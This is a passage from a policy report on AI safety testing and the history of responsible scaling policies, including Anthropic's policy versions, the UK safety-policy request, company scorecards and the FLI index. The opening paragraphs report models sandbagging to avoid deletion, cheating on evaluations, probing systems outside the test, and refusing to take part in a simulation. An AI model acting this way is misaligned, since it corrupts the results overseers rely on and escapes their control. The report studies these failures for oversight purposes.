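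A model may also recognise that it is taking a test. Apollo Research, one of the Taskforce's partners, found that frontier models could reliably distinguish records of evaluations from records of real use, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy institute IAPS. In another experiment, Apollo and OpenAI gave OpenAI's o3 model chemistry questions and planted a note warning that a high score would lead to deletion. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score.

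Researchers call such deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". The o3 experiment gave the model an obvious reason to sandbag, which ordinary tests do not. The British institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model reasoning about underperforming, though a few noticed they were being evaluated and acted differently. This is mildly reassuring, but the search relied largely on what models wrote as they worked, and a model could sandbag without writing about it.

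Tests of what a model tends to do are especially vulnerable, because good behaviour is weaker evidence if the model knows it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models a simulated job as a research assistant in an AI lab and looked for sabotage of safety research. They confirmed no sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to take part. They also examined whether the models could tell the simulation from real use.

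Cheating by models pushes results in the opposite direction. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute checked for cheating had tried to cheat. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked computers outside the exercise. The institute had accidentally made one task impossible, and a model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

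A model that cheats successfully appears more capable than it is, so the institute's staff read the records by hand. They believe no undetected cheating has inflated their published results. Reading the records takes time that testers may not have before a release. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

Shevlane and colleagues had anticipated this kind of criticism, calling evaluation "necessary but *not sufficient*". They wanted developers to keep testing after release, to study models' inner workings as well as their behaviour, and to maintain other safeguards in case the tests missed something. This is a reasonable defence of testing, but it does little to justify releasing a model mainly because it passed.

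### Who has to act on a bad result

The Ada Lovelace Institute's main complaint was that the AI Safety Institute could not stop a release or attach conditions to it, whereas a drug regulator can refuse to approve a medicine. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Parliament to give the AI Safety Institute and other regulators a legal right to examine models and their training data, and to block any model that appeared too unsafe. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run.

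The AI Safety Institute thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. A regulator might therefore approve or refuse models on the basis of unreliable tests. This is a good argument against certifying models as safe, but a much weaker one against a power to block them, because finding a dangerous capability is stronger evidence than failing to find one. A model may pass only because the testers did not try hard enough. But if a model repeatedly helps amateurs to write workable virus protocols, and the testers have ruled out cheating, they have found a real capability.

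Voluntary testing can still change what companies do. The institute reports the weaknesses it finds so that developers can fix them, and the rise from ten minutes to seven hours shows that at least one company had built much stronger defences. But those figures come from two different models, and the institute found that protection varied greatly between companies. A voluntary system has the least influence on developers that choose not to invest in safeguards.

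In September 2023, without waiting for legislation, ARC Evals asked AI companies to commit in advance to what they would do if a test found dangerous capabilities. In December 2026 the EU's AI Act still came closest to legally requiring companies to act on such a result, and pre-release testing in the United States remained voluntary.

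## Responsible scaling policies

ARC Evals wanted AI companies to commit to what it called responsible scaling policies (RSPs). Each policy names the capabilities at which a developer must add protections or stop scaling. The company makes these decisions before a product launch depends on them. "Scaling" means making AI systems more capable by any method, including more compute and better training methods and tools.

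ARC Evals published the idea on 26 September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a post now listed under METR's name. Paul Christiano contributed much of the thinking. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, helped frame the idea and spent months encouraging companies to adopt such policies.

### The five components

ARC Evals thought a good policy should answer five sets of questions:

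- **Limits:** Which findings about a model's capabilities would show that further scaling is unsafe, or might be?
- **Protections:** Which safeguards does the developer need to contain catastrophic risks?
- **Evaluation:** How will the developer catch early warning signs promptly?
- **Response:** If a model passes a limit and the developer cannot improve its protections quickly, will it pause, and how will it handle the model it already has?
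- **Accountability:** How can outsiders check that the developer is keeping its commitments, and what stops it from rewriting them hastily or in secret?

The post uses biological weapons as an example. If tests show that a language model could guide a would-be terrorist through the necessary laboratory protocols, the developer must ensure that nobody inside or outside the company can get this help from the model. It must also secure the model's parameters well enough that no malicious actor can steal them and get round the restrictions.

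If the safeguards against misuse are missing, the developer must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If security is inadequate, the developer must protect the model's parameters as well as it can and stop developing further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. A company with good enough security but poor safeguards could therefore keep training larger models, as long as nobody used them. With both protections in place, it could deploy the model, which matters because the same capabilities would probably help medical research.

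Some capabilities would require protections that nobody knew how to build. ARC Evals suggested that a policy might commit a developer to pause indefinitely if its model could cause human extinction, or could speed up the arrival of such a model by automating AI research.

An RSP of this kind does well on three parts of the four-part test. It specifies the developer as the actor, a capability as the trigger, and better protections or a pause as the duty. It is weak on the fourth part, enforcement, because the developer has to enforce the policy against itself.

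### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic had adopted the first RSP a week earlier, on 19 September. Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework and with helping to design its tests for autonomous capabilities. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely copied from the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms:

- **ASL-1** covers systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program.
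- **ASL-2** covers models with early signs of danger, for instance instructions for bioweapons that are too unreliable to use or no better than a search engine's. Anthropic put its own model, Claude, here.
- **ASL-3** covers models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that show a low level of autonomous capability.
- **ASL-4 and above** had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to write the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3.

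At ASL-3 Anthropic would need unusually strong security. It also promised not to deploy a model if expert testers found any meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse. This promise went further than the White House commitments of July, in which companies promised to run such tests but did not promise to withhold a model that failed them.

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy "implicitly" required the company to pause training more powerful models temporarily if its safeguards fell behind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more direct at the Bletchley summit on 1 November, saying that if a system showed certain dangerous capabilities, "we will not deploy it or train more powerful models" until safeguards were in place (Amodei 2023, *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*).

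Anthropic's board approved the policy and had to approve any change to it, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company. Amodei spent 10% to 20% of his working time on the policy for three months, and another co-founder spent half of theirs.

### From company practice to government proposal

ARC Evals hoped that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) would be a trial run for law. Under this plan, several companies would adopt RSPs, outsiders would compare and criticise them, and the companies would learn which tests and safeguards worked. Governments could then copy the practices and hire the people who had run them. ARC Evals expected outsiders to seek higher standards than the companies had set for themselves.

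The appeal of this plan is speed. In September 2023 nobody knew exactly which tests a law should require, but a company could try a set of tests and revise it within months.

Some politicians were already interested in responsible scaling, and ARC Evals pointed to remarks by Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, and a Californian state senator. The British government soon asked companies about their own versions, which it called "responsible capability scaling". One risk of this attention was that a government reluctant to legislate could treat the companies' promises as enough.

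Readers complained that the post might encourage this, and on 26 October ARC Evals edited it. In the revised passage, ARC Evals predicts that voluntary commitments will be insufficient, describes RSPs as a first step that safety-minded labs could take themselves, and says it does not intend them as a substitute for regulation, "now or in the future". According to a footnote, readers had also worried that ARC Evals would seem to be offering conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause.

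Amodei took the same position at Bletchley six days later, calling RSPs a prototype for regulation. He wanted governments to build testing and auditing regimes from the best parts of several companies' policies, rather than copy Anthropic's policy into law.

### The clause about rivals

If a cautious company pauses, a reckless one may take the lead. ARC Evals therefore suggested that a policy could let a developer exceed its own limits if the developer believed that other companies' scaling posed an unacceptable risk. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking this exception and that its scaling was no longer safe.

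Anthropic's first version of the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. According to Williams and Freund's analysis for GovAI, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company widened the clause in October 2024 to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

The worry behind the clause is reasonable, but the company that wants to continue also decides whether the conditions hold. Siméon Campos, who worked on AI standards, called it the "white knight clause" and asked whether any company would not consider itself the good one. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind could all argue that safety required them to stay at the frontier, and Meta could argue that open models prevented a concentration of power. The duty to inform the authorities is some check, but a company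 would invoke the clause because governments had failed to act, so Campos doubted that this duty would deter anyone.

### The dispute of October 2023

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped to draft the company's policy, made the most enthusiastic case for RSPs. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger (2023) argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. He thought governments did not know how to respond to a general call for a pause but could act on a request to "enact an RSP".

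Under his plan, labs would first promise to stop when their models reached stated capabilities, and governments would then turn those promises into law. Early on, tests would show that models were not capable of taking control from people. Before models became capable of it, researchers would need to learn how to inspect a model's inner workings and rule out hidden aims. If they had not, the labs could not resume.

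Hubinger also argued that companies give up future gains more readily than present ones, so they might accept strict limits on models they had not yet built. Once most of the industry had signed up, he argued, a government could more easily force the rest to follow.

One reader replied that the actual policies were nothing like this. The reader argued that a good RSP would name its tests, the score that triggered each response and the safeguards that would follow, but Anthropic had deferred its plan for the most dangerous systems. The reader also feared that officials would think too highly of the policies, and argued that groups calling a moratorium unrealistic were making one harder to achieve.

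Christiano (2023) defended RSPs more cautiously in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, estimating that a very good one, properly implemented, might cut the risk from AI tenfold. In the discussion that followed, he explained that this figure also assumed international regulation. Even then, he thought it fair to object that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction was not behaving "responsibly", and he doubted that the name was right. He believed that a lasting, enforced global pause that also covered chip production would reduce risk further but would be very hard to achieve.

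He supported RSPs because he predicted they would make effective regulation more likely. He wrote that he would have had significant reservations if he had expected the opposite. He liked the specific test results that would move Anthropic to ASL-3, and thought they would very probably appear before an irreversible catastrophe. But the tests were rough, and Anthropic's board could change the policy without effective independent oversight.

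Karnofsky (2023) conceded more to the critics. In *We're Not Ready*, he wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause AI development immediately, possibly for decades. But he worried about a partial pause, such as one that banned large training runs but let companies keep improving algorithms and building chips. Once it ended, progress might be faster than if there had been no pause.

Responsible scaling policies appealed to Karnofsky as a compromise. People who thought the dangers were remote could agree to stop AI development if certain capabilities appeared, since they did not expect those capabilities soon. He thought regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. These ties are a good reason to scrutinise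 his preference for a policy that let Anthropic continue its work, although he had also said he favoured a pause that would have stopped it.

*Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (Campos, 2023) compared RSPs with ordinary practice in dangerous industries. Under the general standard ISO 31000, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable, then looks systematically for everything that could go wrong, estimates how likely each event is, and reduces the risk to below that limit. American regulators require nuclear reactor designs to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year.

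RSPs set limits on capabilities without specifying how much risk those limits allowed. Anthropic called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the outside world, and Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. ARC Evals had suggested a limit at which a model would enable most people with a life-sciences degree to develop a bioweapon as well as specialists with doctorates could. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable if the model enabled only a tenth of them to do so.

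Campos proposed renaming RSPs "voluntary safety commitments" and adding a prominent warning that governments should not adopt them as public policy. He wanted independent forecasters to estimate risks such as the yearly chance that China or Russia would steal an ASL-3 model. These estimates would have made the companies' assumptions visible, but they might not have settled much, because nobody had experience with such models, whereas regulators have decades of experience with nuclear reactors. Campos informally surveyed forecasters and safety researchers, who estimated the yearly risk of extinction from an ASL-3 system at up to 5%, though their answers reflect how worried they were more than how great the danger was.

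A reader objected that almost everyone already agreed existing RSPs were insufficient, and that the real disagreement was over whether adopting them would make better regulation easier or harder to get later.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted governments to write the rules from the start. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, it published a Safety Standards Policy, which combined regulation with specific safety standards, and a governance scorecard comparing the leading proposals. *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023), sent to British ministers in September, repeats the institute's earlier calls for outside audits, national agencies and licences, and adds that the law should prohibit deployment of any model that fails its audit.

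FLI's approach would fix the main weakness of an RSP, which is that the company judges its own results. Both approaches needed reliable tests that did not yet exist, but FLI's also needed legislation, while a company could begin an RSP with only its board's approval.

### Seoul and the twelve policies

ARC Evals had hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish how they would test their models for severe risks and reduce those risks. Four more companies signed later.

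By December 2025 twelve companies had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not. METR's count of what the policies contain can be set against the five components it had proposed two years earlier:

| Component proposed in 2023 | Closest elements in the published policies | Policies with it, out of 12 |
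|---|---|---|
| Limits | Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protections | Security for the model's parameters | 11 |
| | Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Evaluation | Set times for testing | 9 |
| | Efforts to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |
| Response | Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| | Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 |

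Companies agreed most readily to safeguards and oversight. Conditions for halting development are what make an RSP resemble a pause, but a third of the companies gave none. The policies also differ in what they try to prevent. The policy of Cohere, a Canadian company, deals with harms such as malware and unlawful discrimination, and has no capability thresholds.

The spread of these policies is still a real success for a small non-profit. When Hubinger wrote in October 2023, only Anthropic had one.

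### What governments took from them

European and Californian rules now require something close to an RSP. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. Each framework must explain how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and decides whether a model has crossed them.

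Hubinger and Christiano were right, then, that company policies would help produce regulation. Anthropic (2026) claims that its RSP and similar policies informed both of these texts and New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the policies came first and the resemblance is close.

The rest of the prediction has not come true. SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it lets developers choose their own thresholds, so they can comply easily by choosing undemanding ones. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious protections or a pause under stated conditions. In 2023 he had hoped that governments with strong political will would treat the companies' practices as a minimum, and had acknowledged that if political will was weak, those practices might be the best available. He found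 that officials cared a great deal about which practices were feasible without slowing the industry, and that it was much easier to require what companies already did.

### Anthropic's policy under pressure

Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024. It stopped relying on test results specified in advance, an approach Christiano had praised, and instead required staff to make a case that a model was still well short of a threshold. Anthropic said fixed tests could miss new dangers or raise the alarm too early. It also lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six.

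Anthropic (2026) admits some first-year failures in its public history of the policy. One round of evaluations finished three days late, and some tests left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance. These lapses were small, and outsiders might never have learned of them if Anthropic had not reported them.

In May 2025 *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that Anthropic's testers had found that Claude Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons. The company introduced ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Earlier that month it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

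Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic that January, believes that the company would not have built such strong defences against misuse without something like the RSP. The work required cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a reason to help. He is less sure that the effort on security went to the right things. His account comes from inside the company, but it matches what ARC Evals had hoped a policy would do.

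### The end of the commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, whose drafting Karnofsky had led, and dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains this as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its protections while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

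Anthropic gave three further reasons:

- **Ambiguous tests:** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and such trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.
- **Politics:** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
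- **Cost:** One company might be unable to meet the requirements at higher levels. RAND had described the security needed against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Another of Karnofsky's reasons was the pressure that the policy created. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed the next threshold, it would have to slow down or stop, at great cost to the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. This is a serious flaw in any policy that lets developers judge their own models. Removing the penalty is one remedy, but having outsiders judge the models, as FLI had proposed, would have been another.

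The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the ASL-3 protections but moves most of the stronger measures to the industry recommendations. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The reports cover some models that the company uses only internally. Campos had asked for something like them in 2023.

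Anthropic would still delay in two situations, both involving models that could double the pace of AI progress. If it had such a model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would wait until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the catastrophic risks. If every competitor with such a model could already make that argument, Anthropic would wait until its own protections were as good as theirs. Recognising either situation requires evidence about competitors that Anthropic concedes it will often lack.

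Many critics saw the change as a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treated it as a matter of trust. A commenter on Karnofsky's post at LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI risk, recalled Anthropic employees describing the RSP as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Karnofsky had anticipated this kind of complaint, replying that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and that the clause about rivals had always been there. But he accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Amodei had not mentioned the clause about rivals in his remarks at Bletchley, so people had good grounds for taking the promise as firm.

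Karnofsky also wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a core goal of RSPs. That may be true for him, since he was hoping for regulation, but it fits less well with the 2023 proposal, in which a developer's readiness to pause was one of the five components.

The organisations that had promoted RSPs took the news fairly calmly. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, said Anthropic believed it had to move into "triage mode" because methods of assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), which quoted Time. Williams and Freund of GovAI were rather negative at first but became more positive. They thought it better for a company to be honest than to keep a commitment it would not follow. But they warned that a report admitting high risk would cause much less alarm than a pause, and that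 Anthropic would still largely be "grading its own homework".

Anthropic answered part of that criticism in April by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. Williams and Freund also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for the regulation that would solve it. In June, Amodei began calling for government to have the power to block dangerous models.

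Williams and Freund also worried that companies would copy the retreat but not the new reports. Karnofsky doubts that there is much left to retreat from, because he does not believe such a policy would lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. If he is right, the conditions for halting development that METR found in seven other companies' policies offer little protection unless a government enforces them.

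## The UK's request for company safety policies

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. She asked about responsible scaling, among other subjects, so a company with no such policy would have to admit it in public. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their answers on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection, an American start-up, published its answers later.

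On the same day Donelan's department issued its own guide to what such policies might contain. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) has 42 practices in nine areas. Six of the areas came from the commitments that companies had made at the White House in July:

- testing models, including by red-teaming
- reporting on models and sharing information with governments and others
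- security, especially for a model's parameters
- a way for outsiders to report vulnerabilities
- methods of identifying AI-generated material
- research on the risks of AI

The other three were responsible capability scaling, preventing and monitoring misuse, and controls and audits on training data. A data audit might find material that would make a model more dangerous, so that the developer could remove it.

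Reusing the American list was shrewd, because companies that had made these commitments in July could hardly refuse to explain in October how they were keeping them. Microsoft (2023) marked which of its practices came from the White House commitments and which it had adopted separately. Google DeepMind (2023) described the September request as covering seven areas, so officials may have added two more soon afterwards.

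### From five components to seven practices

Suppose a company fears that its next model will help people carry out cyberattacks. Under the government's version of responsible scaling, the company would assess that risk before building the model, using forecasts and evidence from earlier models as well as tests. It would decide in advance how much risk was unacceptable, and describe the test results that indicated this threshold clearly enough for different observers to agree on whether it had been reached. It could also set a lower "buffer" threshold so that it acted early. For each threshold, the company would name the safeguards it needed before continuing, then check how much risk remained once they were in place.

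The safeguards would depend on the stage of development and use. Some models might need tight security before even the company's own staff used them. The company would release a model on a small scale before releasing it widely. It would prepare to stop training or cut off customers if its safeguards were not ready, for example by warning customers that they might lose access. It would share its risk assessments with governments and other AI companies. Its board might approve the whole policy, named people might be responsible for the main decisions, and outsiders might check that the company kept its promises.

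ARC Evals had published its five components a month earlier, and all of them have a counterpart in the guide:

| ARC Evals' component | The government's practices | What officials changed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Set risk thresholds in advance | Defined thresholds by risk as well as capability, and suggested consulting outsiders |
| Protections | Commit to safeguards at each threshold; adapt them to each stage | Added a check on the remaining risk |
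| Evaluation | Assess risks before development and deployment, and keep monitoring | Added forecasts and the model's possible benefits |
| Response | Prepare to pause | Asked for readiness to pause |
| Accountability | Share details with governments and other companies; set up internal governance and outside verification | Added notice to governments at each threshold |

The department worked on the guide with research institutes, academics, companies and civil society, and CLTR seconded an employee to the department.

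The UK's most useful addition was that companies would notify the authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before release, once they had assessed the remaining risk. ARC Evals had suggested that a company tell the authorities if it exceeded its own limits because of a reckless rival. The government's seven practices contain no exception for that case.

The government softened the commitment to pause, asking companies only to "make preparations to pause". But it also wanted them to commit to proceeding only with specific safeguards in place, which would require them to stop whenever those safeguards were missing. The government dropped ARC Evals' suggestion of an indefinite pause for models that could cause human extinction. It also encouraged companies to keep refining their thresholds but set no conditions for weakening them, although ARC Evals had wanted policies to guard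 against such weakening.

### A menu for the companies

The larger softening was to make the guide optional. The government called it "a potential menu" for a very small number of companies, not "government policy that must be enacted". It said companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them, and that some practices might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable.

Some of the items would have been striking as legal requirements. Before training a model, a company would tell the government how much compute it planned to use, where the compute was and who provided it, and would justify its view that the training run did not pose an unacceptable risk. This is close to applying for a licence to train, except that the government could not refuse. Outside testers would get enough time to test the model, permission to give it extra training, and a version without its safeguards.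 After its first year, the government's own AI Safety Institute was still explaining why it needed this time and access.

By the four-part test, the guide has an actor and a long list of duties, but companies would choose their own triggers, and the only enforcement was the risk of public embarrassment. This pressure was at least partly intended, since ministers told Parliament that publication would "enable public scrutiny" (UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

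### The Cambridge-led review

Within four days, a group led from the University of Cambridge had compared the six companies' answers with the government's 42 practices. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, used a panel of 15 assessors with backgrounds in AI safety, regulation, forecasting and related subjects. The assessors gave 2 points if a company met a practice, 1 if it "maybe" met it and 0 if it did not, so a perfect score was 84. At least two people independently assigned and checked every score.

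| Company | Score | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | Wrote about user data when the question concerned training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | Was still preparing its scaling policy |
| Microsoft | 75% | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | Had not published its scaling policy |
| Amazon | 58% | Did not mention model cards or commit to outside audits |
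| Meta | 48% | Weak on security and on preventing misuse |

Meta's score partly reflects its practice of releasing models for anyone to download. The government had noted that developers who do this have fewer ways to prevent misuse, so Meta could not have done well in that area without changing its release strategy.

None of the six companies invited outsiders to examine its training data or met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being ready to withdraw a model quickly. All six met the practice of conducting safety research, though the assessors suspected that this practice was too vague.

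The scores measure how closely a company's written answers matched the government's list rather than how safely the company behaved. Anthropic lost points for apparently misreading a question, which is little evidence of how it handled training data. It sent its answers to the government on 5 October, according to Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023). The guide came out three weeks later, so Anthropic may not have known the detailed practices the assessors would mark it on.

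Anthropic's 82% was its share of the available points, although the reviewers described it as the share of practices met. A "maybe" earned half the points, so a company that "maybe" met all 42 practices would have scored 50% without clearly meeting any. Every practice counted equally, so a company could have scored zero on the seven responsible capability scaling practices and still reached 83%, slightly more than Anthropic. Microsoft and OpenAI were about one point apart out of 84, and changing a single judgement would have closed that gap.

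The order of the middle three companies therefore means very little, but the gap between them and Meta is too large to dismiss in the same way. The most important finding, that five of the six companies had not published a scaling policy, does not depend on the arithmetic. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues released their spreadsheet so that readers could try different scores, and concluded that regulation was necessary.

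### Soares on what the government left out

The Cambridge group had checked the companies' answers against the government's list. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned about smarter-than-human AI, instead assessed whether the policies were adequate. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, Soares concluded that none came close, and would have given every company an F.

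Soares called most of the requests "fine asks" but thought responsible scaling had the wrong default. Companies planned to keep scaling until they saw a warning sign. Soares would have preferred them to stop scaling and state in advance what would make further scaling necessary.

Soares considered independent risk assessment the main omission, and proposed that a panel of actuaries with no ties to the labs estimate how much danger each lab posed. Their estimates would help determine whether a lab could continue, or what it should pay the public for putting people at risk, much as an insurer sets a premium.

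The guide provided for outside testing of models and suggested independent audits of scaling policies, so the gap is narrower than Soares made it sound. But no outsider in the government's scheme had the job of estimating the chance of a catastrophe, and testers who find that a model can explain how to make a virus have not made that estimate. Actuaries would face the same difficulty as the forecasters Campos had proposed, because they would have no past losses to work from.

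Soares also wanted governments to plan for when the leading labs announced that they could not safely continue and smaller groups were close behind. Preparing each company to pause does not address that situation.

Soares's colleague Matthew Gray read the answers more closely and found surprisingly little in them to judge. One company, for example, offered up to $15,000 for reports of security flaws and another up to $20,000, and Gray doubted that the difference mattered. He thought a proper comparison would need the companies' track records. Even so, Soares, Gray and the Cambridge assessors all ranked Amazon second from last and Meta last.

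### A closer look at the highest score

The Cambridge assessors thought Anthropic did particularly well on responsible scaling. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) tested that judgement for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They divided the government's seven scaling practices into 27 more detailed recommendations, chose seven that they considered essential to reducing catastrophic risk, and compared Anthropic's policy with those.

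They admired much of it, including the plan for a pause and the use of forecasts alongside tests. But, like Campos, they found the thresholds too vague, such as the "significant increase" in misuse risk that defined ASL-3.

Under Anthropic's tentative threshold, a model would reach ASL-4, the next level of danger after ASL-3, when AI became the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cited an estimate that, without AI, the chance of a bioweapons disaster killing more than 1,000 people was already above 1% a year. On their reading, AI would have to add about as much risk again before a model counted as ASL-4. The most tolerant limit they found in other industries for accidents on that scale was 0.01% a year, a hundred times lower.

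A threshold of this kind also moves with the ordinary risk. If advances in biotechnology raised that risk to 10% a year, the risk from AI could also rise to 10% before crossing the threshold. Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted absolute limits, and suggested that a government agency or an industry body should eventually set them for everyone. They conceded that small probabilities are hard to measure, and proposed using descriptive thresholds too.

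Anthropic gave the best answer of any company, but its policy was weakest on the government's own addition. It promised very little that would let a government find out about a dangerous model in time to act. The policy mentioned consulting governments only in the clause about reckless rivals, and it left outside verification of test results until ASL-4, whereas IAPS wanted this to begin at ASL-3.

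### From the request to the AI Safety Index

In October, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* described a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" that the company was still writing. OpenAI filled this gap in December with a 27-page Preparedness Framework, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical in several categories of risk. OpenAI would release a model only if safeguards brought its rating down to medium or below, and would stop developing one that it could not bring below critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

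OpenAI had begun this work before it published its answer, so the British request may only have sped it up. But the request established a habit of reporting to governments before summits. Ahead of the Paris summit in February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported the company's progress on the Bletchley and Seoul commitments, starting with the framework. At Seoul, companies had promised to publish the kind of policy that Donelan had only been able to request.

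Outsiders also continued to grade the companies. FLI published its first AI Safety Index in November 2024 and has produced three more since. FLI does not list the British exercise among the index's inspirations, but it does credit two later projects by Zach Stein-Perlman, who co-wrote the Cambridge review.

For the Future of Life Institute's latest *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, including test results, governance and "existential safety", the institute's term for plans to control AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The table compares the companies' overall grades with those in the previous edition, *AI Safety Index* (2025), and also shows grades for two of the six areas.

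| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F | F |

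Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its average fell from 2.31 to 2.28 on a scale that runs to 4.3. xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is more substantial.

The index comes closer than the Cambridge review to what Gray wanted, because it covers some of the companies' conduct, such as how they respond to serious incidents and treat whistleblowers. But FLI cannot verify most of what companies report about themselves, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey.

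The panel is independent of the companies, but some of its members have taken public positions in the wider debate. Stuart Russell signed both 2023 statements, David Krueger initiated the extinction statement, and Robert Trager of GovAI co-wrote the July 2023 paper on licensing. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company can therefore lose credit for its political positions as well as its safety precautions. That might affect a close ranking, but it would not explain nine poor grades for existential safety.

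The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Several companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States, but some of these lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold, which was one of the options the British government had listed in October 2023.

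## The international summit and what it agreed

A national law on testing or compute binds only the companies within its jurisdiction, so supporters of such laws also wanted governments to act together. On 7 June 2023 the United Kingdom announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. GovAI, CLTR and FLI each then published advice on what the summit should achieve.

### Who asked for a summit first

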